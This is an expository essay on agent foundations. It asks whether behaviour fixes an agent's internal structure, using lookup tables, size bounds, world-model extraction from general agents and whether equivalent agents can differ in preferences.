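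Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant but are no evidence of the copier's own ability. On this view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, so intelligence fails the rule. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. If that is right, the example does not show that intelligence depends on anything besides behaviour.

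Garrabrant did not accept the table as a direct counterexample, because perhaps the only way to obtain a table that acts like an agent is to search for it with an agent-like architecture. The longer form of the conjecture allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as such an architecture. The conjecture would then cover the digger wasp *Sphex*, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus.

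This reply saves the conjecture, but architecture may no longer be a property of the program, because two identical copies of a table can have different histories. Knowing that the program's author was a good planner also does little to help a designer predict what the program will do after a modification.

### Assumptions about size

Behaviour can reveal more about structure if one also knows something about the program. The rule then has to hold only for those members of the class that satisfy the additional assumption. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposes to limit the length of the program. The proposal has several parts:

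- a varied class of environments, so that no simple trick works in all of them (in a class of mazes without loops, following the left wall always leads to the exit);
- a measure of how well a program performs across all the environments within a given time;
- a filter that keeps only programs that come close to ideal performance and whose descriptions are no longer than a fixed limit;
- a degree of agent structure, which might be 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values.

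The limit on length is meant to exclude tables, which grow exponentially with the number of rounds, but it must allow at least one ideal agent, or nothing would pass the filter. The hoped-for theorem would give the least agent structure a program could have, given its length, running period and performance. This minimum would approach 1 as the period grew and the other two requirements tightened. Altair does not call this a conjecture yet, because most of its terms have no exact definition. The theorem might also be false, because some short programs might perform perfectly in the long run without any agent structure.

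One part of the plan, excluding tables by their size, already has a precise form. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, considers a black box that receives strings and returns strings. A program that computes a function has a fixed length however many inputs one tests, but a table needs an entry for each tested input and each output. Suppose a tester has tried N inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different strings. The table then has 2N distinct entries. It can store short codes in place of the strings, but the codes must remain distinguishable, so they take an average of at least log₂(2N) bits each. The table therefore takes at least

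2N × log₂(2N) bits,

plus whatever the program needs to search it and decode the entries.

Harwood's example is a box that seems to append a thousand zeros to any string it receives. If its program is 10,000 bits long, 502 correct answers are enough to rule out a table, because a table with 1,004 distinct entries would take at least 10,011 bits. The box might still fail to append the zeros to some other string, because it could be computing a different function that agrees on those 502 inputs.

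The bound is less useful for agents. An agent with two actions has only two possible outputs, so a program could condense a long history into a few bits and then look up the action in a tiny table. Harwood accepts that the number of distinct outputs limits what one can conclude about tables used somewhere inside a program. The result rules out only programs that store every tested pair. In a sense, the copying agent is itself a small table, with eight entries for its update rule and two for its policy, but unlike the table with a million rows, it reuses the same entries in every round.

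### What robustness adds

Assuming finite memory also allows conclusions about an agent's structure. The setting is a sequence of environments, each containing the one before, and a growing list of goals. The agent receives a goal and a starting state along with its history. Its score in each environment is the sum of its probabilities of success over all combinations of a goal and a starting state. A table agent has a specified action for each input on a finite list and takes the same default action for every other input.

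Suppose an agent has to find a numbered room by turning left or right at a junction, where a sign shows the way. Half of the rooms are on each side. One agent has a table of the correct turns for 1,000 rooms and turns left for any other room. With 10,000 rooms, it finds those 1,000 and half of the rest, or 5,500 in total. An agent that always turns left finds 5,000, and one that follows the sign finds all 10,000.

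The general argument has four steps.

1. A finite list can mention only finitely many combinations of goal and starting state. For all others, the table agent takes its default action throughout.
2. Its lead over an agent that always takes this default action therefore never exceeds some constant, however large the environment becomes. An agent whose lead over every constant agent grows without limit cannot be a table agent.
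3. Such an agent must choose at least two different actions for infinitely many inputs each. If only one action had infinitely many inputs, one could list the remaining inputs and make that action the default, which would give a table agent.
4. Now assume that the agent is a finite automaton that reads its input one symbol at a time. If the input has at least as many symbols as the automaton has states, the automaton must visit some state twice. For each of the two actions there is therefore a loop that the automaton can go round any number of times and still end with that action.

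Robust performance and finite memory together thus imply some structure, because the automaton has to treat infinitely many inputs alike. The structure is modest, since even the copying agent has such loops, and nobody would say that it plans. The assumption of finite memory is essential, because an agent that keeps its full history can behave in exactly the same way without ever returning to an earlier memory state, so it has no loops.

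### Extracting a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that one can compute an approximate model of the environment from the policy of any sufficiently general agent. This theorem only seems to contradict the lookup table. Their agent sees the environment's full state and receives a goal, which one can treat as part of its starting memory. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as general if, for every goal of this kind, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

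The extraction works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with an unknown probability P. The agent chooses to press button A or button B, then has to pull the lever ten times. If it pressed A, it succeeds when the hatch opens at most r times, and if it pressed B, it succeeds when the hatch opens more than r times.

1. Ask the agent to pursue this goal for each r from 0 to 10, and record which button it presses first.
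2. The agent cannot influence the hatch, so the best it can do is choose the likelier outcome. If P is 30%, the hatch opens at most twice with a probability of 38% and at most three times with a probability of 65%. An optimal agent therefore presses B for r = 0, 1 and 2, and A from r = 3 onwards.
3. An observer who sees the switch at r = 3 can infer that P is between about 26% and 36%. More pulls would narrow the range.

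Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives estimates of all the transition probabilities. For a true probability P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 50%, δ = 0.2 and n = 1,001, this is 2.5 percentage points. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them, but the average error of the extracted model still fell in proportion to 1/√n. The agent must be able to achieve goals with several steps. If it is optimal only for goals about the next state, no method can determine the probabilities from its policy, even roughly.

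Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and do not see the full state, provided that δ is below 1/2. This holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without receiving any sign that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, such an agent could be optimal without any knowledge of the hidden states. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) recovers a model of what the agent will observe, assuming that a tester can reset the environment.

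### Why a lookup table can contain a world model

Now suppose a table answers the questions about the lever. It has eleven rows, one for each r, with B in the first three and A in the other eight. The table doesn't contain the number 30%, and the program that reads the table does no arithmetic with probabilities. But anyone who counts the B's can infer the same range for P. A planning agent that stores 30% and calculates the odds for each bet would press the same buttons.

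The theorem and the counterexample are therefore compatible. The extraction uses only the policy, so it gives the same result for every agent that gives the same answers. Behaviour can establish that a model can be extracted, but not where the information is or whether the agent uses it to plan, since the table and the planner differ in both respects. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that their proof establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one.

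Part of the apparent conflict comes from the term "world model". According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), its meaning remains ambiguous, and one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a world model. Every sufficiently general agent has a world model in that broad sense, but behavioural equivalence does not settle whether it has one in the narrower sense of a component it consults before acting.

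How much a policy reveals about its environment depends on how many goals it covers. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. If all possible transition dynamics are equally likely beforehand, a deterministic policy of this kind provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of that environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, and 46 bits cannot specify them with any precision. Richens and colleagues can recover the probabilities because their agent's policy covers many goals.

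Competence also constrains memory, as the theorem of Yamin and colleagues in the first section showed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for bets on future events. An agent with low average regret must have different memory states for most histories that call for opposite bets by a wide margin. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets, and neither agent's memory distinguishes more histories than those bets require, their memories are the same up to relabelling. Like the smallest equivalent machine, this is a minimum for every agent in the class, and an agent can always remember more, as a table with a row for every history does.

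The best argument against the table is practical. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, a 2025 paper, argues that a table would be infeasibly large in any complex setting and could only interpolate naively when given an unfamiliar goal. Both points are sound, but neither concerns two equivalent agents. The first is about size, which fails the rule. The second is about a difference in behaviour, since a table that failed on new goals would not be in the same class as an agent that succeeded.

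Structure is worth investigating because tests cover only part of what an agent might encounter. Knowing that a program computes a function rather than storing examples helps to predict what it will do on untested inputs. In a discussion of the post on lookup tables, Harwood agrees that if two programs give the same output for every conceivable input, there are few interesting differences between them. This seems right for prediction, as long as nobody changes the programs.

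### Preferences of equivalent agents

On one view, two equivalent agents cannot want different things, because preferences are just a summary of choices. Savage's representation theorem supports this view. If an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and its preferences determine both its utility function and its beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly uses an agent's policy and a model of its environment to infer a reward function that the agent might be maximising. Equivalent agents make the same choices in every environment, so any method that uses only choices must attribute the same preferences to both.

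An agent's behaviour may still be consistent with many reward functions. If a reward function assigns the same reward to everything, every policy is optimal for it, so no behaviour can rule it out. Richens and colleagues note that fully identifying a reward function requires optimal policies from several environments. They also point out that one may be able to assign a utility function and a world model to an agent that acts purely at random, although it needs neither.

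On the other view, preferences depend on the mechanism that produces the choices. Block recounts an argument by Chisholm and Geach that someone who wants an ice cream cone will take it only if they recognise it as one and have no stronger reason to refuse it. Behaviour therefore depends on both desires and beliefs, and different combinations of them can produce the same behaviour. Putnam added the example of perfect actors, who feel pain but never show it, or who act as if they were in pain when they feel none.

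Requiring equivalence in every environment excludes many examples of this kind. Suppose one agent wants tea and believes that the left cup contains tea, while another wants coffee and believes that the left cup contains coffee. Both reach for the left cup. But if they learn from what they see, they will behave differently in an environment that shows them the contents. The post *Isomorphic agents with different preferences* asks for agents whose behaviour is identical in many circumstances but not in all. One suggestion was a spy who lives like an ordinary person but sometimes steals information. The spy and an ordinary person are not equivalent, so their different preferences do not count against the first view.

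Two agents stay equivalent if neither ever revises its belief about the cups, because both then reach for the left cup in every environment. On the first view, both prefer reaching left. On the second, one wants tea and the other wants coffee. The difference becomes visible if a programmer edits both agents to believe that the tea is on the left and the coffee is on the right. The first agent still reaches left, but the second now reaches right.

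The choice between these views therefore matters to a designer mainly when someone might edit or retrain the agents. The first view predicts everything the agents will do as long as their programs stay the same. The second view is more useful for predicting the effect of an edit, but it requires looking inside the program and is hard to apply to lookup tables. A table has no separate entry for preferences, so either it has none or its preferences are those of the people who filled it in, as with the intelligence of Block's machine.
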